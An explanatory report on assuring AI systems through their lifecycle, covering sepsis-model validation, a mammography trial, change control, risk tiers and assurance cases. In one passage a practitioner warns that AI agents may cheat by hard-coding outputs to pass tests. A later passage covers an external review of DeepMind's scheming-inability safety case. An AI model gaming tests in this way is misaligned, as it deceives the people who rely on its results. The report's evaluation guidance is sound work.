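Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores, updated every 15 minutes, with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

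Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

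This gap reflects a failure of construct validity, not drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and timed the onset of sepsis by when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. Hospitals could have found this problem by checking the model against their own patients before switching on the alerts. The result was not limited to Michigan, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and got 0.65.

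Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. On the same visits, the original version scored lower at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

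The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff. Even with suitable settings, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

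### Does the system do any good?

Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the new model saves lives. An accurate alert helps only if it reaches someone who did not already suspect sepsis, that person acts on it, and the treatment works. It could also do harm by drawing nurses away from other patients.

To find out, a hospital would need an impact evaluation. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), a supplement to the Treasury's general evaluation handbook, says that few such studies of AI exist. It advises evaluators to first write down how they expect the system to produce benefits, their assumptions and what could go wrong, and then to consider a randomised trial. Because software makes it easy to control who has access, an organisation can randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it.

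If a trial is impossible, evaluators can look for a fair comparison. Suppose waiting times fall from 30 days to 18 at benefit offices that adopt the tool, and from 30 to 25 at offices that do not. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 12 days minus five, or seven days, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. For complicated reforms, the guidance also recommends methods that combine several kinds of evidence to explain how a change came about, without measuring the exact size of the effect.

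AI systems often change during an evaluation, so the guidance recommends quick studies during the rollout, a fuller one afterwards, and repeats if the system changes substantially. Evaluators should also report which model they studied.

### What a randomised trial of breast screening found

The Swedish MASAI trial is one of the best examples of an impact evaluation of AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software helped radiologists spot suspicious areas and scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers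 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This rate measures benefit better than the number of cancers detected, because screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They do not establish the 12% reduction that AusDoc's headline presents as fact. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval, 18%, was just within that limit.

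Screening also caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A health service short of radiologists therefore has good reason to adopt the trial's procedure. However, the trial did not establish whether fewer women die, and a service that used different software, or let one radiologist read every scan, could not rely on its results.

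### Finding harms nobody planned to measure

Every measure described so far requires someone to choose the outcome first. Interviews might reveal that some housing benefit claimants turn down extra shifts, because any change in income sends their claim back to an officer and delays the rent. Neither the tool's error rate nor its average waiting time would show this, and forecasts made before launch might have missed it too.

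The UK guidance suggests outcome harvesting for such cases. Evaluators collect evidence of any change, expected or not, and work backwards to find out whether the system contributed. For the benefit tool, they could read complaints and appeals, and interview claimants, landlords and advice workers. Staff can add incident reports, including near misses that an officer caught.

Reports like these can reveal that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, describes under-reporting, incomplete records and no count of how many people used the device without trouble. Complaints may triple because the department added a button for making them, even if the service is no worse, and they may fall because people have given up complaining.

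AI incident reporting has further gaps. Rao and colleagues found that public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, and that practitioners were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour. Pop-up surveys are not much better, because most people ignore them and unhappy people are more likely to answer. The department should therefore approach some claimants itself, including people who never complained. If several of them mention lost shifts, it can add a question about working hours to a larger survey to measure the problem.

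### Which changes should trigger a new assessment?

Not every update needs a new assessment, but an assessment can't be relied on indefinitely because the system changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

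The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider determined in advance.

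A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if the AUC on separate test data falls by no more than 0.01. Such a plan probably wouldn't cover using the model on children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults. The manufacturer should compare each update with the original model as well as the previous one, because ten updates could each lower the AUC by 0.01 and pass, but together lower it from 0.85 to 0.75.

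Change control plans cover changes to the device, but a system can also become unsuitable while its code stays the same. A new law, a different group of users, a serious incident or a confirmed drift alarm should prompt reassessment. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example with quarterly reviews, in which staff must revalidate a model if its AUC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included a plan for surveillance after launch.

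### What to check at retirement

Much less has been written about taking systems out of service. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* recommends that plans for a model's life cycle include replacing it when necessary, but somebody also has to decide when to replace it. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its improved sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

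Before replacing a system, an organisation should check that the new one works better on the organisation's own cases. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts, which allowed a direct comparison. If people will take the work back instead, the organisation needs to confirm that enough of them still know how to do it.

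The housing benefit department would also have to find every other service that uses the tool's output, since a fraud check, for example, might fail without warning when the data stop arriving. It would need to assign unfinished claims to officers and close the tool's access to personal data. Claimants may appeal after the tool is retired, so the department should keep the model version and the records behind each decision for as long as an appeal is possible, and delete the data it no longer has a reason to hold.

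## Which method suits which stage of the lifecycle?

Once a system is in use, its owner can still install an update or change an alarm limit, but reconsidering whether to use AI at all is expensive. A method's value therefore depends partly on when a team uses it. DSIT matched nine types of method to the seven stages of a system's life.

| Method | Scoping | Data | Design | Development | Deployment | Live | Retirement |
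|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Compliance audit | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Certification | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Conformity assessment | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Formal verification | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Performance testing | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Bias audit | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Impact evaluation | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Other ongoing testing | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

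This narrows the choice at scoping to three methods. For live operation, DSIT marks all nine as applicable, so a team with a limited budget can't tell which of them would be best. DSIT was not trying to rank the methods. Organisations that wanted to assure their systems often did not know which techniques existed, according to CDEI's *From principles to practice launching the portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2023).

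Some of the ticks are debatable. A bias audit covers inputs as well as outputs, but DSIT does not tick it until development, by which point replacing biased training data means retraining the model. The table also leaves out risk assessment, and DSIT does not define "other ongoing testing". At scoping, a team has little to test except the current service or an early prototype.

### What to do at each stage

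A more useful guide starts from what exists at each stage and which decisions the team can still change cheaply.

| Stage | What exists | Still cheap to change | Methods to start with | Result to hand on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A problem and the current service | Whether to use AI, and for which decisions | Risk and impact assessment, legal check, measurement of the current service | Decision to proceed or stop, list of possible harms |
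| Data preparation | Possible training and test data | Sources, labels, groups covered | Compliance audit, counts of errors and gaps, bias checks | Record of the data's origin and limits |
| Modelling and design | Candidate models and a plan for staff | Type of model, role of human reviewers | Small performance tests, revised impact assessment | Chosen design, pass marks, properties to prove |
| Development | A working version | Faults in the model and software | Performance tests, bias audit, red teaming, any proofs, conformity assessment | Results for a named version, recommendation on launch |
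| Deployment | The system with real staff and a few real cases | Size of the rollout, instructions, staffing | Pilot, user tests, rehearsal of a shutdown | Normal performance figures, alarm limits, named owner |
| Live operation | Logs, outcomes, complaints | Settings and limits on use | Monitoring, impact evaluation, interviews, periodic audits | Decision to keep, change or stop |
| Retirement | Past decisions and services that depend on the system | Plans for the replacement | Compliance audit, final impact evaluation | Lessons for the next project |

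Kim and colleagues say that problems are typically easier and less costly to fix when assessors find them early. They do not measure the saving, but a late change means redoing more finished work. If the housing benefit team notices during data preparation that it has few claims from self-employed people, it can collect more. If it notices after launch, it must also retrain the model, repeat the tests and review decisions it has already made.

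Design choices also limit which methods will work later. A team that wants to prove that a higher income never increases a payment must choose a network small enough to verify, or put that rule in ordinary code. The team should also set its pass marks at this stage.

In development, the cheapest test that could rule out the tool should come first. If a test on 200 claims finds a 20% error rate, there is no point in paying an outside auditor to examine that version. Test scores also need human review. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that evaluation must check whether AI agents are cheating, such as by hard-coding outputs to pass a test. A pass rate would not reveal this, but someone who read a sample of the agents' work might notice.

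A result is useful to the next stage only if somebody has the authority to act on it. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sets decision points, or gates, for UK public services. At the end of a pilot, the team has to compare the AI with a manual or rule-based alternative and say what would make it stop or redesign the project. The possible decisions are to proceed, change direction or stop.

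### Why judgement dominates early and never disappears

At scoping there is no system to measure, and the main question is partly about values. The housing benefit department has to decide whether faster payments justify letting a tool approve claims that no officer has read. Measurement can still help. If a count of recent claims shows that most delays come from missing documents, a better form may help more than AI would. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed impact assessment, treats it as a risk in itself if nobody evaluates whether building an AI system is the right approach.

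Organisations often seem to reach this question late. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public incident database and found that 77 had been in use before their owners stopped them. The database relies on public reports and misses most projects that ended quietly, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners. They described 12 abandoned projects, nine of which ended before or during model evaluation.

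The reasons differed too. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases, while the practitioners more often described problems with data, performance, money or their own organisation. This was a small survey of volunteers, but it suggests that scoping should cover whether the data exist and who will pay for maintenance, as well as who might be harmed. The practitioners also described five projects that they thought should have stopped but that went ahead.

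Once the tool is live, the department can count thousands of outcomes, but it still has to decide which results are acceptable. Suppose the tool cuts the average wait from 30 days to 18 but raises the share of eligible people it wrongly refuses from 1% to 2%. Even if both figures are exact, officials could disagree about whether to keep the tool. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for city governments, would make continued use depend on a report covering the system's errors, patterns of disagreement about contested values, and the outcome of deliberation on them.

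A public body can also commit in advance to asking the scoping question again. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause, under which the body would evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing.

### Where official guidance is thin

The UK's cross-government testing framework gives teams more help with timing than DSIT's table does. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets it out for a network of government testers. The framework has seven phases, from planning to monitoring, with example outputs for each. For example, planning produces a list of risks and performance targets, and validation ends with a recommendation on whether to launch. In the operational readiness phase, also before launch, the team checks that staff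 can override the system and measures how long a shutdown takes. The framework covers retirement only briefly, under monitoring.

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a preprint, compares four other frameworks that UK departments encounter: one from the US standards institute NIST, the AI principles of the intergovernmental OECD, the EU's AI Act, and the UK government's AI Playbook. It divides a system's life into four phases. "Activation" is the handover into live service, when the team records what normal inputs and performance look like. "Learning" means using experience from live operation to improve later designs and purchases, including those of other departments.

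| Phase | NIST | OECD | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Live operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Learning | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

"Dense" means the framework names the activity and gives some practical detail, "partial" means it names the activity without that detail, and "implicit" means readers have to infer the activity.

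The gap at activation matters because monitoring depends on a baseline. However, the ratings are one person's judgement, and the preprint discloses that this person runs a company that builds tools for activation and live monitoring. The choice of phases also affects the result, since a framework that covers launch and monitoring together will appear to cover activation poorly when activation is rated separately. The preprint gives the source and reason for each rating, so another researcher could check them.

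The cross-government framework, which was not among the four, fills part of the gap. Under it, teams should have performance figures from the live environment, working alerts and a record of who approved the launch. It offers less on learning. Teams should compile lessons when they retire a system, but they have no set way to pass them to other departments. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published three months after the preprint, encourages but does not require departments to share their logs of AI risks with central government.

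Even before deployment, a stage can have good guidance but lack good tools. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and found that only 82 came with any evidence of validation, which could be as little as a hypothetical case study. Of those 82, about 49 dealt with statistical modelling, but only 14 with whether AI would improve on the current service. About 19 covered deployment and 22 monitoring. The preprint treats everything before deployment as one phase, so its "dense" ratings hide the shortage of tools for scoping.

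### What a low-risk use can omit

Few organisations have enough staff to apply every method to every tool. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, practitioners in business services consistently said that people do the validation and that the work is growing faster than they can review it. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) accepts that "not every project needs every test", and its 2026 operating model sorts uses into four tiers.

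| Tier | Example | Main checks | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching documents without personal data | Basic tests, usage logs, light privacy and security checks | 70% |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants | Wider tests, bias screen, light red teaming, drift alerts | 85% |
| R3, high | Benefits triage | Formal validation, expert panels, full red teaming | 92% |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences | Independent assurance, external audit, quarterly recertification | 95% |

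A tool that helps staff search published policy documents therefore does not need expert panels, full red teaming, an external audit or an entry in the public register of government algorithms. It still needs a named owner, a way for people to override it or switch it off, a monitoring plan, evidence that disabled staff can use it, and a record of decisions. If staff begin using its answers to decide claims, the team must reclassify it.

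The model is unclear about impact assessments. In one place it requires privacy and equality assessments at every tier, but in another it requires only a "legal screen" at R1. CDDO describes its guidance site as work in progress, so this may change. Meanwhile, a team can follow the UK government's 2024 guidance, which says any system using personal data needs a data protection impact assessment.

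The accuracy figures need similar caution. A housing benefit tool that just met the R3 minimum could get 8,000 of every 100,000 claims wrong, and an error that delays a claim by a day counts the same as one that leads to someone losing their home. CDDO treats these figures as defaults that departments may tighten. As with Canada's questionnaire, the people responsible for the service also choose its tier, so someone outside the team should check the classification.

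How much checking a system gets should depend on its risk, but the right kind of check depends on the question being asked. Boban suggests formal verification or external audits for high-risk systems, but a formal proof could not settle which homeless people should be housed first.

### When a supplier keeps changing the model

Many organisations buy a general-purpose model instead of building one. The buyer has no part in the supplier's data preparation or development, and the supplier may replace the model while the service is running. A sequence of stages that ends in one approved version therefore seems a poor fit for these buyers.

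The stages still apply to the system the buyer builds around the model. Suppose the housing benefit department buys a language model to summarise claimants' letters. At scoping, the department decides whether officers should rely on summaries at all. During data preparation, it collects letters for tests and decides what personal information the supplier may receive. At the design stage, it writes the model's instructions and decides when an officer must read the original letter. When the supplier updates the model, the department repeats the tests it ran at the end of development. It needs to return to scoping only if the update changes what staff use the system for.

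CDDO bases the response to a supplier's change on the tier. At R1, the service's owner only has to be told. At R2, the team reruns its tests and compares the bias results. At R3, the team pauses the affected work until it has revalidated the system. At R4, the whole service stops until a senior official approves its return. CDDO also bans "silent updates" at every tier.

A buyer cannot enforce that ban alone, because the supplier may not announce every change. *Beyond the Questionnaire* suggests standard government contract terms that require version records, a log of changes and access to test data from the live service. The department can also run the same test letters every week and look for changes in the answers.

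A test of an update should compare the old and new versions' answers on each letter, because the overall error rate can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 1,000 letters wrong and the new one gets 38 wrong. The new version may have corrected 27 of the old mistakes and made 25 new ones, most of them in letters about disability.

The department can realistically pause a service only if officers can still do the work without the model, so it has to keep enough trained staff or arrange another supplier. It also cannot audit training data it is not allowed to see. Powell and Oswald (2024) point out in *AI Assurance for UK National Security* that AI supply chains are hard to map, although buyers need to evaluate legal, ethical and security concerns throughout them. If a supplier will not provide the evidence, the buyer can choose another or limit the model to tasks where an officer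 would notice a mistake before it affected a claimant.

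## How are judgements and test results combined into one decision?

Before a system is released, its owner may have workshop notes, test scores, an audit report and a monitoring plan. To decide whether these are enough, safety engineers rely on an assurance case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a top claim about the whole system. For the US Department of Defense, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes claiming that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will do what its owners intend without creating unacceptable risks. No test could check a claim that broad, so whoever writes the case divides it into sub-claims that evidence can support. The argument is the reasoning from the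 evidence to each sub-claim, and from the sub-claims together to the top claim. It also includes assumptions, which *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), defines as claims accepted without further support.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could break the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, such as a test having too few cases. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

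Specialists working separately can all approve a system with a serious fault, which is one reason to write everything into a single argument. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a security test and a mechanical safety review. The security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and the safety reviewers check the moving parts. Neither team tries a doctored image that makes the robot's AI misread its surroundings and move dangerously.

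### A tool for urgent chest X-rays

Suppose a group of hospitals is short of radiologists, and chest X-rays wait an average of six days to be read. The hospitals are considering an AI tool that flags X-rays with signs of lung cancer so that radiologists can read those first.

At scoping, the hospitals hold a workshop with radiologists, radiographers and patients. The participants decide that the main harm would be missed cancers in people with lung scars from old tuberculosis. Scars can hide a tumour or look like one, and the supplier trained the tool mostly on X-rays from places where tuberculosis is rare. A cancer that the tool misses could also wait longer than it does today, because flagged X-rays would go ahead of it. The workshop therefore sets a required sensitivity of 90%, both overall and for people with these scars. (Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the tool flags.)

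The top claim is that using the tool at these hospitals gets cancers read sooner, without an unacceptable delay for any group of patients.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the serious harms | Workshop, past incidents | Some affected patients had no say |
| The tool flags at least 90% of all cancers | Test on past X-rays | The test may leave out cancers that radiologists missed |
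| The tool flags at least 90% of cancers in people with tuberculosis scars | Test on past X-rays | The test may include too few of these people |
| The test X-rays resemble the hospitals' own | Comparison of scanners and patients, silent trial | A hospital may buy new scanners |
| Radiologists read flagged X-rays quickly and the rest within a set time | Restricted release | The tool may flag too many X-rays |
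| Staff would notice a fall in performance and could switch the tool off | Monitoring plan, rehearsal | Confirmed diagnoses may arrive months late |

If the tool flags enough cancers in the test, and the test X-rays resemble the hospitals' own, it should flag most cancers in real use. If radiologists also act on the flags, those patients get an earlier reading. Bloomfield and Rushby would call the sub-claim about harms a side claim, because its purpose is to show that the other sub-claims cover everything important. In this example, it depends almost entirely on judgement.

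The hospitals then test the tool on 400 past X-rays from people with confirmed cancer, 40 of whom had tuberculosis scars. The intervals for error rates below use the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula.

| Patients | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 380 of 400 | 95% | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| With tuberculosis scars | 36 of 40 | 90% | 76.9% to 96.0% |

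The interval for all patients is entirely above 90%, so the test establishes that sub-claim. It does not establish the sub-claim about people with scars, even though the measured figure is exactly 90%, because a tool that flagged only 80% of their cancers would still flag 36 or more out of 40 about 8% of the time.

The hospitals could narrow the top claim by leaving people with scars out of the scheme. But staff may not know who has scars until someone reads the X-ray, and people with scars would lose any benefit from the tool. Testing more cases from this group could settle the question. If the tool flags 95% of their cancers, about 140 cases would be enough to put the whole interval above 90%. If its true sensitivity is exactly 90%, more testing will not show that it is higher.

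The hospitals choose a silent trial, in which the tool scores every new X-ray but nobody sees or acts on the scores. They decide in advance to continue until they have confirmed 200 cancers in people with scars, which takes 14 months. The tool flags 190 of them, or 95%, with an interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. This establishes the missing sub-claim using the hospitals' own scanners and patients. The team also finds that the tool gives no score to 3% of X-rays, mostly from one portable machine. They add this doubt to the case and deal with it by sending X-rays without a score to the front of the queue.

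A silent trial cannot show what radiologists will do with the flags, so two hospitals use the tool for three months under close supervision. It flags one X-ray in six. Flagged X-rays now wait one day on average, and the rest wait seven. The radiologists read no more X-rays than before, so the overall average is still six days. For patients with cancer, the average wait falls from six days to 1.3, but the one in 20 whose cancer the tool misses waits a day longer than before.

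The hospitals' board judges this exchange acceptable, on condition that no X-ray waits more than ten days, and records its reasons in the case.

After the full launch, the team compares confirmed cancers with the tool's flags each month, counting people with scars separately. It expects only about 14 cancers a month among them. If sensitivity for this group fell from 95% to 80%, the tool would miss about three cancers a month instead of fewer than one, so the team might need several months to be sure of the change. The team can also use the written case to see what to recheck when something else changes. If a hospital buys new scanners, for example, the team must recheck whether the test X-rays still resemble the hospitals' own, but it need not repeat the rehearsal for switching the tool off.

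### Mistakes in combining evidence

Averaging the scores for each sub-claim can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose that before the silent trial the team had scored its six sub-claims 9, 10, 4, 9, 9 and 9 out of ten, with the 4 for people with scars. The average would be a high 8.3, even though the tool might miss nearly a quarter of cancers in the group that workshop participants were most worried about. Overall sensitivity can hide the same weakness. If the tool had flagged only 30 of the 40 cancers in people with scars, the interval for its overall sensitivity would have run from 90.6% to 95.5%, and it would still have passed.

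In Kim and colleagues' framework, outside assessors rate a system on 41 subjects, such as technical feasibility and monitoring. The overall grade is based on the lowest rating rather than the average. This stops a good score from hiding a bad one, but it can be harsh. A system with no written record of one stage gets the same overall grade as a system that also fails its tests, so readers also need the separate ratings.

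People can also overlook a weak assumption when they have a precise number. Suppose the 400 test X-rays included only cancers that a radiologist had spotted at the time. The test would not measure performance on the cancers that radiologists miss. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a conclusion needs several independent claims to be true, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each. If the hospitals are 99% confident in the measured result but only 70% confident that the test cases are suitable, they can be about 69% confident in the conclusion. A much larger test that raised the 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to that figure, while checking the test cases until the 70% became 90% would add about 20 points.

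Some evidence would look much the same whether or not the claim was true. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for thinking about this is

(*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*))

where *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *P*(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for useless evidence. A tool with a true sensitivity of 96% would pass the silent trial about 89% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 2% of the time, which gives 0.96. Now suppose radiologists enjoy the supplier's demonstration. If they would do so 90% of the time with a good tool and 80% of the time with a bad one, the measure is only 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to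 exact probabilities, but the comparison is useful either way.

Counting evidence from shared data as independent is the easiest mistake to overlook. Suppose the supplier, a university and an outside auditor each test the tool, and each has a 10% chance of passing a tool that isn't good enough. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three pass a bad tool is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

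But suppose all three used the same 400 X-rays, and there is a 5% chance that these X-rays are so easy that any test on them would pass a bad tool. If the X-rays are sound, each tester has a 5.3% chance of passing a bad tool for some other reason, which keeps each tester's total at 10%. The chance that all three pass it is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or one in 20, which is 50 times higher. The extra reports protect the hospitals from one tester's carelessness, but not from a fault in the X-rays. This is why the silent trial was worth more than a fourth test on the old X-rays would have been.

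Researchers have tried to build such rules into a calculation for the whole case. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give each claim three numbers that sum to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Their method adds up independent evidence, averages dependent evidence and allows for doubt about the reasoning. In their example, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86 even when the assessors fully believe all the evidence, because each step of the argument introduces a little uncertainty. Some of their formulas require independence, which they acknowledge is often missing in practice, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset or model.

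A team can find out which doubt matters most by changing one number in such a calculation and watching the result. But the final figure is a poor basis for approving a system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for calculating confidence, which found that every method could give implausible results after small changes to its own examples. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate these figures to make a weak case look rigorous.

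### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), completed the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, concludes in its executive summary (reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fatal fire hazard was among them. Ministry of Defence staff later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

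The review blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and says this belief reduced the safety case to paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base took no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also criticised military safety cases in general because they were written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to examine what might make it unsafe.

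The X-ray case could go wrong in the same way if the supplier wrote it, no radiologist read it, and the result for people with scars appeared in an appendix as "90%: requirement met".

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role. In a statement titled *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

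The problem persists, including outside the armed forces. The UK's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that nuclear operators write safety cases for their own use and not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since replaced two of its safety case guides with a simpler one, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

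### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that people who write a case for a system tend to see evidence that supports it. Their remedy, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) part of the case itself. For each defeater, the team must show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to address it, or openly accept the remaining risk. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an Assurance 2.0 case is incomplete until the team has dealt with every potential defeater.

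That rule would have stopped anyone from calling the Nimrod case complete while 40% of its hazards were open. But it might not have saved the aircraft, because staff could still have closed the fire hazard by rating it "tolerable".

To guard against such convenient answers, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. This team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. At the hospitals, it would argue that the tool delays cancer diagnosis for some group of patients, probably starting with the four missed cancers among the 40 people with scars.

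*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for doubts depends on the reviewers' expertise and biases, and may be superficial. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard record for each doubt, including the assumptions behind it and the reasons for dismissing it, so that others can check them. A team under pressure to launch can still write down a poor reason for dismissing a doubt, so the record is most useful if someone outside the team reads it.

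Outside review is feasible but takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to DeepMind's published case and found poorly supported assumptions, overlapping evidence and unresolved doubts. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of the method.

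Comparing results with and without an assurance case would give better evidence. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* examines how far these methods meet people's needs and what kind of research could find out. One experiment would be to plant known faults in a system, give some reviewers an assurance case and others the same evidence without the argument, and count how many faults each group finds.

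### Testing a third-party framework

Kim and colleagues tested their framework on real systems and presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Under the framework, outside assessors interview people involved with a system, from senior managers to the people it affects, and examine its data, code and documents. They then rate both how the organisation worked and what it produced.

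The researchers applied the framework to two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The company had already withdrawn the tool. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. The agency was still testing it. The researchers also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions on the framework.

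The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The company had built its labelling tool partly because managers wanted to be seen using AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use its tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge when people left, which supports the researchers' advice to start assurance early.

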